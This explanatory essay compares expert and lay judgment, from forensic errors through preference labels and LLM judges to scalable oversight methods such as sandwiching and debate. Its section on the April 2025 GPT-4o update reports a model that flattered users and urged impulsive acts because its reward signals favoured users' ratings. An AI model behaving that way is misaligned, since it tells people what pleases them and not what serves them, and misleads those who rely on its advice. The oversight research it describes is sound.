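Across studies, experts miss unexpected objects about as often as novices do. *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) combined 14 studies with 1,153 participants and found that 56 percent of experts and 62 percent of novices missed the unexpected object. The data were compatible with anything from a moderate benefit of expertise to a slight disadvantage. The fingerprint result may therefore apply only to objects that resemble what a particular group of experts has learned to ignore.

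Known-answer tests exposed these oversights, since the researchers knew what was in the images. A majority vote of novices would have missed even the large gorilla in the fingerprint, because only 45 percent of them noticed it. A better rule for unexpected findings is to investigate if anyone reports one, though this produces more false alarms. If five novices look independently and each has a 45 percent chance of noticing, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one of them does, but only a 41 percent chance that a majority does. For five analysts with a 10 percent chance each, the chance that at least one notices is 41 percent. This rule wouldn't have helped on the lung scans, since no novice saw the gorilla. Hults and colleagues suggest a further review by people who are looking for something else.

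### The same case file

In 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. The FBI matched a fingerprint from a bag of detonators to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Three FBI examiners and an independent court-appointed expert agreed on the match. Spanish police then traced the print to an Algerian man, and the FBI withdrew its identification.

Four independent opinions would have been very strong evidence. In the experiment by Robson and colleagues, an expert's answer of "same" had a likelihood ratio of 6.5, so four independent answers would multiply the odds of a match by nearly 1,800. But the later examiners knew that a colleague had already declared a match. If they would have agreed however the prints looked, the four opinions together have a likelihood ratio of only 6.5.

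Knowledge of the case does not fully explain the error. The US Justice Department's Inspector General found that the two men's prints were unusually similar and that the FBI examiners did not know Mayfield was a Muslim when they first declared the match. Examiners working independently might have made the same mistake.

*Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) tested whether information about a case can change a fingerprint examiner's conclusion. Five experienced examiners had agreed to be tested at some unknown time in the next year. A colleague then showed each of them a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match about five years earlier, in a real case. Two other examiners, who knew nothing about the experiment, had confirmed all five matches. The colleague falsely said that the pair was the one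 the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. Each examiner was told to ignore this background and look only at the prints. Three now said the prints definitely did not match, one said there was too little information to decide, and one still said they matched.

Five people is a very small sample, and few real cases come with such a strong hint. No comparison group saw old pairs again without a story, so some of the answers might have changed anyway, as some of the biologists' answers did in the lynx study. Later work used less extreme information. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* cites an experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17 percent of their earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found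 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines showing that examiners' expectations can influence their conclusions.

Not every experiment finds that information about a case affects fingerprint examiners' judgments. In *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material*, Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues (2024) gave examiners and students different amounts of case information. Hiding the information, or removing only the irrelevant parts, made no detectable difference to their judgments. Case information can clearly sway examiners, but how often it does so in ordinary work is uncertain.

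When outside information such as a confession influences fingerprint examiners, it may change their cutoff for declaring a match more than their ability to tell prints apart. Suppose a confession led the experts in the experiment by Robson and colleagues to accept half a standard deviation less similarity before saying "same". Under the signal detection model, they would then recognize 89 percent of true matches instead of 77, but would wrongly match 25 percent of non-matching pairs instead of 12.

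Some forensic scientists argue that examiners should have information such as a suspect's confession because it makes their conclusions more accurate. A confession is evidence of guilt, but the jury will also hear about it, and if it has already influenced the fingerprint result, the jury counts it twice. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a mathematical analysis by Bill Thompson, which found that when irrelevant information lowers an examiner's cutoff for declaring a match, the risk of convicting an innocent person can increase greatly. Some laboratories now give fingerprint examiners only the prints.

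One piece of information can also bias several kinds of expert. *Biased and Biasing* gives the example of police who wrongly tell investigators that a death was a homicide. The investigators may then fail to collect evidence of suicide, and the pathologist may hear the same thing before the autopsy. Their conclusions will look like independent confirmation, and nobody can go back for the missing evidence. Birdwatchers' own expectations can lead them to report rare species falsely, whereas here a whole group gets its expectation from a single source.

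In Mayfield's case, a second police force with a better candidate exposed the error. Lay people would have been a poor safeguard, since the evidence suggests they are easier to sway. In *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) gave 43 fingerprint specialists and 86 medical students six pairs of prints each. Some participants also saw another examiner's conclusions, which in one condition supposedly came from an internationally recognized expert. The conclusions influenced both groups, but the students more strongly. The specialists who saw them became more reluctant to declare a match and made four errors, while the students made 46. Even dividing the students' errors among all 86 gives an error rate of about 9 percent, compared with 2 percent for the 28 specialists who saw the conclusions.

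### Bite marks and hair

Sometimes the experts' whole method is unsound. Keith Harward spent 33 years in prison in Virginia for a murder and a rape committed in 1982. Six forensic dentists had concluded that his teeth matched bite marks on the surviving victim. In 2016, DNA from the crime scene pointed to another man, and the state's supreme court declared Harward innocent.

The dentists relied on a doctrine they had all learned. It holds that everyone's front teeth are unique, that a bite transfers their pattern to the skin, and that a trained examiner can read it there. In *Bitemark Analysis*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (2023), a US government agency, reviewed the research and found that the data support none of these claims.

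A simple test of agreement could have revealed the problem much earlier. A 2016 report on forensic methods by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology describes an experiment in which 38 certified examiners looked at photographs of 100 injuries. The first question was only whether there was enough evidence to say if the mark was a human bite, and the examiners were unanimous on four of the 100. On each of the other 96, some of them must have been wrong. Harward's six dentists agreed, but if the later ones knew what the earlier ones had concluded, their agreement added little evidence.

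Comparing hairs under a microscope is a less extreme case, because examiners can see real differences between hairs. Their mistake was to assume that two hairs that looked alike must have come from the same person, when nobody knew how many other people's hair would have looked the same. In a study published in 2002, FBI scientists used DNA to recheck 80 pairs of hairs that examiners had found to be similar. Nine, or 11 percent, came from different people. The other 71 may include more errors, because the test used mitochondrial DNA, which maternal relatives share.

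In 2015, the FBI announced the first results of a review of its examiners' past testimony about hair evidence, conducted with the Justice Department and two organizations that represent defendants. Examiners had given hair evidence against the defendant in 268 trials, and their testimony contained scientifically invalid statements in 257 of them, or 96 percent. Defendants in at least 35 of the 268 trials were sentenced to death. The invalid statements exaggerated the evidence, for example by claiming that a hair could have come from only one person, so the 96 percent figure does not show how many of the matches were false. But 26 of the FBI's 28 examiners had made such statements in testimony or reports, so the fault evidently lay more in what the laboratory taught and tolerated than in a few careless individuals.

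DNA exposed both methods, often because prisoners and their lawyers had fought for years to get the evidence tested. The jurors who heard the testimony and convicted were lay people, and they had little reason to doubt a doctrine that every expert in the field accepted. Lay people shown only the photographs of a bite mark would probably have read them no better than the dentists did. But they might have caused less harm, because without the doctrine they would have had no reason to claim they could identify a person from a bruise.

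### Why the errors lasted

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein held opposite views of expert intuition. Kahneman had studied how judgment goes wrong, and Klein had studied how firefighters and others make good decisions under pressure. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to work out when to trust expert intuition, and agreed that developing real skill requires two conditions. The clues available in the environment must reliably predict what is true or what will happen. People must also be able to learn these patterns through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

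Fingerprint comparison meets the first condition well, because ridge patterns stay the same for life. Trainees can practice on prints from known fingers, but in casework examiners rarely find out whether they were right. Bite marks meet neither condition. Skin stretches and swells, so the same teeth can leave quite different marks, and dentists had no reliable way to learn who had made them.

The feedback the dentists did get was worse than none, because a conviction seemed to confirm the identification even though the dentist's testimony had helped to produce it. Kahneman and Klein recount a similar story about a doctor in the early twentieth century who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The doctor examined patients' tongues by touch without washing in between, and so gave them the disease.

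Doctors had accurate feedback about knee pain all along from their patients' reports, but a doctor who trusted the scale could attribute the extra pain to stress. Prompt feedback does not help much if experts can use the accepted theory to discount it.

Experts who rarely learn of their mistakes may come to believe they make almost none. *Cognitive Bias and Blindness* reports a survey of 403 experienced forensic examiners in 21 countries, who generally considered their own judgments nearly infallible. Most thought they were immune to bias or could reduce it through willpower, and many saw bias in other fields and other examiners but not in their own work. Fewer than half supported blind testing, in which examiners don't receive information that could bias them.

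Kahneman and Klein also warn that professionals can be skilled at some parts of their job and not at others, without knowing where their skill ends. In a study by Pena and colleagues, fingerprint examiners were better than students at comparing fingerprints but no better at comparing shoe prints. An examiner's confidence with fingerprints may carry over to shoe prints even though the skill does not.

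In mathematics, feedback is unusually clear, but it can take decades to arrive. Researchers gradually reduced the number of steps needed to multiply two large n-by-n matrices from about n³ to about n^2.37. Many expected the exponent to reach 2, the lowest conceivable value, since just writing down the answer takes n² steps. Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof in November 2026 that the exponent is exactly 9/4. Polling more mathematicians would not have revealed the mistake, because they all knew the same history of improvements, and lay people would have had no basis for an opinion. The expectation did little damage, though, because mathematicians distinguish between what they expect and what they have proved, a distinction that the hair examiners' testimony blurred.

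### Outcomes as labels

DNA tests and patients' own reports exposed these errors because neither came from the experts. Developers can likewise train or test a system on what later happened or what the people affected experienced, instead of on expert opinion. This would have been especially valuable for knees, where having experts grade another million X-rays would not have added the missing information.

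The developer still has to choose the right outcome to predict. Whether a patient later had a knee replaced would be a worse label than a pain questionnaire, though it may sound more objective, because doctors rely partly on the old grades when they decide who gets surgery. A system trained to predict surgery could therefore miss what the scale misses. Grote and Keeling cite a related problem with a program that health systems used to decide which patients needed extra care. It predicted each patient's future medical costs, which were recorded accurately but were a poor measure of illness. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the program underestimated how much care Black patients needed.

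Experts' decisions can also change the outcome, which can make outcome labels misleading even when the experts are right. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a model that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they had sent these patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have withheld the care that was keeping these patients alive.

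A safer first step is to check expert labels against outcomes before replacing them. If a grade captures everything that matters about a knee, patients with the same grade should report about the same pain on average across groups. But a gap of 9.7 points remained after accounting for grade, and finding it did not require a neural network. The cause cannot be identified from the gap alone and could have been stress, the questionnaire or the knee. Developers can still use the gap to see where the experts' labels may be missing something and which patients to ask.

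## Expert and crowd labels in training and testing language models

Usually, no later outcome shows which of two chatbot replies was better, so developers depend on preference labels and have to decide who gives them. To find out how much that decision matters, researchers need a dataset in which experts and lay people judged the same replies and each person's answer was kept. Few datasets meet both conditions. Jha tried four and could use only two. In one of the others, no two people had judged the same item, and the other didn't record who gave which score.

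The larger of the two usable datasets, MultiPref, contains 10,461 comparisons between replies from six language models. Two crowd workers and two experts judged each comparison on a five-point scale. The experts passed a screening, but MultiPref also calls them crowd workers, so they may differ less from the rest of the crowd than practicing doctors or lawyers would.

The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1 percent of items. Two people who disagree have no majority, so their label depends on a tie-breaking rule. Depending on the rule, the experts and the crowd pick opposite winners on 2.5 to 29.8 percent of items. Jha's main analysis avoids this problem by using only the items on which both members of each group agreed.

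| | MultiPref: experts and crowd | MT-Bench: the benchmark's authors and recruited experts |
|---|---|---|
| Items on which each group was unanimous | 2,885 | 246 |
| Groups gave different labels | 23.6% | 30.5% |
| Groups named opposite winners | 9.2% | 8.5% |

Where the labels differed but the winners were not opposite, one group had called a tie and the other had picked a winner.

These figures don't show that expertise caused the differences. Suppose experts and crowd workers had identical tastes, with 82 percent of each group preferring the same reply on every item. Two people from the same group would sometimes both be in the minority by chance, so when a pair of experts and a pair of crowd workers were each unanimous, they would pick opposite winners about 9 percent of the time. Jha does not report how often one pair of experts contradicts another, which we would need to know to rule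 out this explanation. A dataset with four experts and four crowd workers per item would allow that comparison. The similar figure for MT-Bench, where neither group was a lay crowd, is also a reason for caution.

### Why a ranking can stay the same

Jha also ranked the six models by how often their replies won. The order was the same with the experts' labels as with the crowd's, as it was for the six models in MT-Bench.

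Averages can hide many changes to individual labels. If a model appears in 1,000 comparisons and a switch from experts to crowd reverses 90 of them, 45 in the model's favor and 45 against it, its win rate does not move at all. In MultiPref the reversals did not cancel completely. Switching from experts to crowd moved the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Two models trade places if the difference between their shifts is larger than the gap between them. That difference has a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so

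P(two neighbors swap) = Φ(−gap / 2.6)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Models 4.3 points apart have a 5 percent chance of swapping. The closest pair in Jha's ranking was 0.8 points apart and had a 38 percent chance, but it happened to keep its order.

A longer ranking has smaller gaps between models and more pairs that could swap places. Jha imagines ten models spread evenly over the same range, 2.2 points apart. Each neighboring pair then has a 20 percent chance of swapping, and there is an 86 percent chance that at least one of the nine pairs swaps. With 20 models, that chance is above 99.9 percent.

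The 0.86 is a rough estimate. Jha supports it by pointing out that the same formula gives a 28 percent chance of a change among six evenly spaced models, which matches the result of repeatedly resampling the real data. But the real models were not evenly spaced, and with their actual gaps the formula gives a chance of about 60 percent. The match therefore looks like a coincidence, and the formula may exaggerate how often rankings change. A change can also be minor, such as seventh and eighth place swapping. Ranking changes matter less to a buyer who wants one of the best three models than to a company that advertises being first.

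### Uses that depend on each label

A reward model learns from individual labels, so reversals between crowd and expert labels can affect it even when they cancel out in a ranking. Suppose the crowd tends to prefer longer replies and the experts shorter ones. If all six models write replies of similar length, switching from crowd to expert labels barely changes the ranking. But a reward model scores a reply by its features, regardless of which model wrote it, so if it trains on the crowd's labels it will learn to reward length. Jha expects reversals to harm reward models in this way but did not train any.

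Jha tested LLM judges, which developers often validate by reporting how frequently they agree with people. Three open-weight models each judged 2,500 MultiPref comparisons, with every pair of replies shown in both orders. The agreement figures in the table cover only the comparisons on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders.

| LLM judge | Agreed with experts | Agreed with crowd | Reversed its choice when the order changed |
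|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 24.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 23.7% |

All three judges agreed more with the crowd than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. When Jha counted every item, the gaps shrank to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and for two of the three judges the true gap could have been zero. Other choices mattered far more than whether the labels came from experts or the crowd. When Jha changed only the answer format, a judge gave the same verdict on just 47.2 percent of 500 items.

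Nobody knows why the judges lean toward the crowd. Jha first suspected noise in the labels. If noise were the cause, the most consistent judge should have shown the largest gap, but it showed the smallest. Another possibility is that developers trained the judges on labels from paid crowds. Jha could not test this because the origin of that training data is not public.

An older experiment found a larger gap in the same direction. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4's choices between pairs of replies with those of ten dietitians, ten clinical psychologists and 20 lay people. GPT-4 agreed with the lay people 80 percent of the time on both subjects, but with the dietitians only 64 percent of the time and with the psychologists 60 percent. The experts agreed among themselves about 73 percent of the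 time. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with the experts by four percentage points and lowered its agreement with the lay people by four. Each subject had only 25 questions, though, so four points is equivalent to one question.

The experts' explanations suggest what GPT-4 missed. It tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, whereas the psychologists worried that too much detail could overwhelm a patient. It also overlooked harmful advice that the experts noticed, such as a suggested diagnosis based on a couple of vague symptoms.

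### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released and quickly withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model's sycophancy also included validating people's doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and well liked. One ChatGPT update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users' ratings can favor more agreeable replies.

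The relative weight of two signals can decide which reply wins even if neither signal changes. Suppose the total reward is

R = main score + λ × user rating

and a frank reply beats a flattering one by 1 point on the main score but loses to it by 3 points on the user rating. The frank reply earns more only while λ is below one third. Above that, training pushes the model toward flattery. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

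Before the release, the new version did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. The company also had employees who specialize in model behavior talk to the model at length. Some said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and did not name sycophancy as the problem. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the users' approval and its testers' impressions, and it chose the users' approval.

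The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

This was not a controlled comparison of experts and lay people, because OpenAI changed several things at once, and it describes its explanation as an early assessment. The testers were experts in how OpenAI wants its models to behave, so they were judging the model against the company's own standard. Users were not simply wrong, since they presumably did like the replies when they rated them, and their feedback after the release was among the signals OpenAI was monitoring when it decided to withdraw the model. But a rating given seconds after reading a reply measures how pleasant it was to read and cannot record later effects, such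 as whether the reader regretted quitting a job.

OpenAI has since said that it will hold back a release over behavior problems even when the only evidence is its testers' impressions. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that one default personality could not suit all 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week.

### Translation

Machine translation is a field that has relied heavily on crowd labels. The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) ranks systems by human ratings, and it often used crowd workers to rate translations into English. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators judge many of the same Chinese–English translations from the 2020 contest, including two sets by human translators.

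Six of the professionals rated each passage from 0 to 6. Another six marked every error they could find. Most minor errors counted for one point, a major error for five, and a passage too garbled to analyze for 25. Crowd workers also used the 0–6 scale.

| Translation | WMT crowd: rank of 9 | Crowd, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals, error points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | not rated | 5.09 | 4.34 | 3.43 |
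| Human B | 9th | 5.03 | 4.29 | 3.62 |
| VolcTrans, the professionals' top-rated machine | 1st | 5.04 | 4.03 | 5.03 |

WMT's crowd ranked a human translation last, while the professionals ranked both human translations ahead of every machine translation. But WMT's workers compared each translation with an English reference instead of the Chinese original, which can penalize a correct translation that is worded differently from the reference. The two middle columns are a fairer comparison because both groups used the same scale. The crowd's scores for the human and machine translations are almost identical, while the professionals' scores clearly separate them, partly because three professionals rated each passage and only one crowd worker did.

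The result shows that a crowd's ratings can stop being useful as translation systems improve. Anyone can tell a garbled translation from a good one, but noticing that a fluent sentence has the wrong meaning takes more skill. Freitag and colleagues found that most automatic scoring programs matched the professionals' ranking better than WMT's human ratings did. The systems in the study are long out of date, so the result doesn't measure how good machine translation is now.

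WMT has since given priority to professional translators, according to *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025). Hiring standards still matter, though. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), researchers hired annotators under stricter requirements than WMT's and had them follow nearly the same procedure. These annotators marked 3.34 errors per passage, compared with 0.65 for WMT's.

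Knowledge may not be the main reason for that gap. The better-qualified annotators spent a median of 2.46 minutes on each passage, while WMT's annotators spent 34 seconds. That works out to roughly 1.4 errors marked per minute for the first group and 1.1 for the second, so much of the difference could come from patience, or from pay that made patience worthwhile. A higher error count can also reflect harshness rather than accuracy. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) reports that professional translators' error marks improved when someone reviewed them, which suggests even professionals miss errors on the first pass.

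Expert labels may now be most useful for building and checking automatic graders. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes a language-model system that finds translation errors about as well as human experts do, for about a twentieth of the cost. Its developers needed new expert annotations to show this.

### Fiction and advice

Trained and untrained readers can disagree about fiction without either group being wrong, because there is no single correct judgment of its quality. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had language models and human writers imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. The human writers had trained in graduate writing programs. Readers compared one human passage with one AI passage, without knowing which was which, and chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's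 style. The readers were 28 people from the same kind of writing program and 516 college-educated members of the public.

In the first round, the models worked only from instructions and examples. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT, or trained it further, on each author's complete works. The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage. The paper gives odds ratios for the first round, which are converted to percentages here using a method that reproduces the paper's published percentages for the second.

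| | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only: closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Instructions only: better written | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned: closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned: better written | 58% | 70% |

In the first round, a developer would have drawn opposite conclusions about writing quality from the two groups. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages. The trained writers' earlier choices were therefore a response to those particular passages, and clichés seem to have been part of the reason. An AI-detection program identified most of the first-round AI passages, and the more obviously artificial a passage was, the less the trained writers liked it. The density of clichés accounted for about a sixth of that effect. General readers were much less sensitive to it.

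The trained writers also agreed with one another far more than the general readers did. On writing quality in the first round, kappa was 0.41 for the trained writers and 0.08 for the general readers. The general readers may have more varied tastes, as the researchers expected, or many of them may have read quickly and chosen almost at random. Asking them to judge some pairs twice would help to separate these explanations. The trained writers' agreement doesn't prove that they have better taste, since they had attended similar programs and some had written the human passages, though nobody judged their own.

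Experts and lay people may also judge a reply by different criteria. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), five dietitians, five math teachers and ten lay people who had used such services wrote criteria for grading chatbot replies. For a request about breakfast cereal, one dietitian wanted the reply to recommend cereals with less than 20 percent of the daily limit for added sugar and at least 10 percent of the daily value for fiber and for protein. A lay participant wanted every ingredient listed. Lay people also asked for affordable suggestions, plain language and a clear layout. Language models asked to write criteria mostly restated the request.

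Most of these criteria are compatible. A reply can respect the sugar limit and also be easy to read, so a developer who has both groups vote only on which reply is better creates some of the disagreement. The criteria also depended on when people wrote them. The experts wrote many of theirs before they saw any replies. Once people had read the replies, all the groups' criteria became more alike, because everyone reacted to what the replies contained. Experts who see only finished replies may therefore be less likely to notice what all the replies left out.

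### When experts disagree, change their minds or get it wrong

Hiring experts does not guarantee consistent labels. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists practiced using the scales together in a 90-minute session, then scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. Only about 27 percent of the variation in scores came from differences between the replies. The rest came from differences between the psychiatrists and from inconsistency.

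The psychiatrists disagreed most about boundaries, meaning whether a reply made the chatbot's limits clear. One gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, and explained in an interview that a high score required the chatbot to say outright that it was an AI and not a professional. Another thought a reply deserved a high score if it did not pretend to be therapy and suggested getting help. Averaging a 2 and a 4 gives a 3, a score neither psychiatrist thought was right.

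Jafari and colleagues conclude that such disagreements reflect different philosophies of care, so better instructions could not resolve them. That seems too pessimistic for disagreements about boundaries. Whether a reply states that it comes from an AI is a matter of fact, and the psychiatrists would almost certainly agree on it if asked directly. They would still disagree about whether every reply should say so, but a developer could settle that openly as a policy instead of leaving it to whichever psychiatrist scored the reply.

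The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, where scores differed from the average by 0.60 points, and least about replies on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, where they differed by 0.46. The gap between these figures is modest, and three psychiatrists trained in the United States cannot represent their profession. No one rated the same reply twice, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement was principled and how much came from the raters' moods.

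Individual experts change their minds. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, had experts score business proposals and rescore some of them about three months later. Only 37.5 percent of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. They don't report how many proposals were rescored, and the percentages would fit as few as eight scores. Ordinary users are not very consistent either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people who compared the same chatbot replies twice preferred the same one in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74 percent when they had first called their choice much better and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better. Asking people how strongly they prefer a reply is therefore an easy way to identify the labels they are most likely to change.

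Lin and colleagues also asked nine experts to describe how they scored proposals, and gave these descriptions to a small language model being trained to imitate the experts. For seven of the nine, the model was less accurate than when it was given only the expert's background. The experts may have been unable to put their real reasons into words, or the model may have been too weak to apply the descriptions.

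Some expert labels are wrong. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of very difficult questions that academics and other specialists wrote to test AI models. In 2025 the research organization FutureHouse used an AI research tool and a group of human experts to check the benchmark's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It reported that published research contradicted about 29 percent of the official answers. The benchmark's makers checked the biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and put the figure at about 18 percent.

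The way the makers selected questions helps explain why there are so many errors. They kept questions on which leading models were marked wrong, including those where the model was right and the answer key was wrong. Suppose specialists submit 100 questions, five with wrong keys, and the models correctly answer 80 percent of the other 95. The makers discard those 76 questions and keep the remaining 19 plus the five with wrong keys, which raises the share of wrong keys from 5 to 21 percent. A perfect model would score about 79 percent on the resulting test, and anyone who trusted the key would conclude that the model still needed much improvement.

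### Who writes the labels now

Developers have been relying more on specialists to train and test their models. For HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark, OpenAI had 262 physicians help write criteria for grading replies in 5,000 health conversations. For GDPval, another OpenAI benchmark from 2025, experienced professionals in 44 occupations compared AI models' work with that of human professionals, without knowing which was which. Two professionals who graded the same pair agreed 71 percent of the time. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that Elon Musk's company xAI had laid off about 500 general annotators and planned to expand its team of specialists tenfold.

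It is hard to tell how far this has gone across the industry. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis that found that after 2022 the developers of major models virtually stopped reporting who their annotators were or how they had trained them. Specialists are a sensible choice for labels about medicine or law, but a less obvious one for judging whether a reply is friendly or easy to follow. The psychiatrists disagreed widely about warmth, and the dietitians' clients knew what confused them.

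### Comparing the remedies

The easiest remedy is to say who the annotators were, which takes a sentence or two. Jha recommends this whenever a developer reports how often an LLM judge agrees with people, because the figure can change by several points depending on who those people were. Disclosure doesn't change the labels, but it lets readers see, for example, that a "human" score for medical advice came from people with no medical training.

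Keeping each person's label costs little more and makes it possible to look for differences between groups later. Each annotator also needs a code number. Xu and colleagues welcome the release of individual annotations for HelpSteer2, a widely used dataset of rated replies. Jha could not use that dataset, partly because it did not identify the annotators. MultiPref has code numbers for its 227 annotators, and *RE-PO* (2025) describes a training method that uses them to estimate each person's reliability and gives less weight to unreliable annotators. Models trained this way did better on a standard chatbot test.

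There are two reasons to be cautious about that result. First, like Dawid and Skene's algorithm, a method that infers reliability from agreement can penalize experts who are right when the crowd is wrong. Second, an LLM judge graded the test. The researchers got similar results with a second LLM judge, but this check would miss a bias toward crowd preferences if LLM judges generally share it.

Separating questions of fact from questions of style goes further, because it changes what people are asked. A dietitian can judge whether a meal plan is safe for someone with kidney disease, while a lay reader can judge whether it is clear. Each group then labels what it knows about, and experts spend less time on layout. Jafari and colleagues suggest measuring agreement separately for each question before deciding whether to average the answers. The developer still has to combine the labels into one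 reward, which can go badly when a popular signal outweighs a more important one, as the GPT-4o update showed. For medical advice, a safer rule would first reject any reply with a dangerous error, then choose among the rest by user preference.

Developers can also send only the difficult items to experts. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tested this on transcripts of tutoring sessions. Two experts had spent six months writing and revising a codebook, a set of rules for labeling what tutors say. The researchers had six language models apply the first draft of the codebook to 6,595 remarks. Experts then labeled some of the remarks on which the models disagreed most and explained why they chose those labels, and a language model used their explanations to rewrite the rules. Language models matched the experts' labels 64.9 percent of the time with the rewritten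 codebook, compared with 57.8 percent with the version the experts had spent six months on. The rewrite took only a few more hours of the experts' time, but they already knew the project well, and newcomers might not do as well in so little time.

A developer who consults experts only when crowd workers disagree will miss items on which the crowd agrees but experts take the opposite view. The two crowd workers agreed on all 2,885 items in Jha's main analysis, so this method would have sent experts none of them, including the roughly 265 on which both experts preferred the other reply. The developer could not have found those 265 by looking for closely matched models either, because experts and crowd differed about as often when one model was much better than the other. Sending experts a random sample of the items the crowd agreed on, along with the items that divided it, would address this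 problem. More than two experts should judge each of these items, because two who contradict the crowd may be unusual among experts.

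## Using expert answers to test overseers who know less

Experts can check a crowd's labels because they know more than the crowd does. If an AI model comes to know more than the experts, developers will have to judge answers that neither they nor the experts fully understand. Scalable oversight researchers look for ways to supervise such a model. Their ideas are hard to test because someone has to know the right answers to tell whether an idea worked.

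Experts have mostly yet to rely on models that know more than they do, but researchers can already study this situation with lay people. When a lay person asks a chatbot about tax law, for example, a tax lawyer can check afterwards whether the person ended up with the right answer.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed experiments of this kind in 2021. Researchers call them sandwiching, because the model sits between lay people and experts in ability. Bowman and colleagues set out a research program built on the idea in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). It works roughly like this:

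1. Researchers pick a task on which the model knows more than lay people, but experts can still reliably mark its answers.
2. Lay participants supervise the model with the strategy under test until they are satisfied with the answers. They get no help from experts.
3. Experts, or an answer key that experts wrote, show how good the answers really are.
4. The researchers revise the strategy and run the experiment again.

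Experts have to stay out of the second step, because nobody will be able to help when the experts themselves know too little. If the researchers repeatedly revise a strategy using the same questions, it may end up working only on those questions, so the last round needs new ones.

Bowman and colleagues tested the simplest strategy they could think of, in which people chatted with an unreliable model and then answered questions themselves. One task used exam questions from many academic and professional subjects, and the other used questions about long texts that participants had too little time to read. On both tasks, people with the model did substantially better than both the model alone and people without it. The researchers describe the strategy as working imperfectly but surprisingly well. However, they only collected participants' answers and did not train a model on them.

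### Debate and weak-to-strong training

In a debate, two models argue for different answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. The hope is that a judge who could not find the flaw in an argument alone can still recognize it once an opponent points it out. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested this with debaters who had read a story and judges who had not. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent without one. When language models acted as judges, the figures were 76 and 48 percent.

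One way to express such a result is as the share of the gap that the method closed:

Share of gap closed = (score with the method − score without it) / (expert score − score without it)

Debate closed 70 percent of the gap for the human judges (28 of 40 points) if people who had read the whole story would score 100 percent, and 88 percent of it (28 of 32 points) if they would score only 92 percent. When a method is scored against the truth, errors by the experts therefore make it look better than it is.

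Weak-to-strong training replaces the lay person with a small model. Researchers train the small model on correct labels, have it label new items, and train a large model on those imperfect labels. They then use the same formula to compare the large model with a copy trained on correct labels. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) lists this method among those that researchers have assessed by sandwiching, although no lay people take part.

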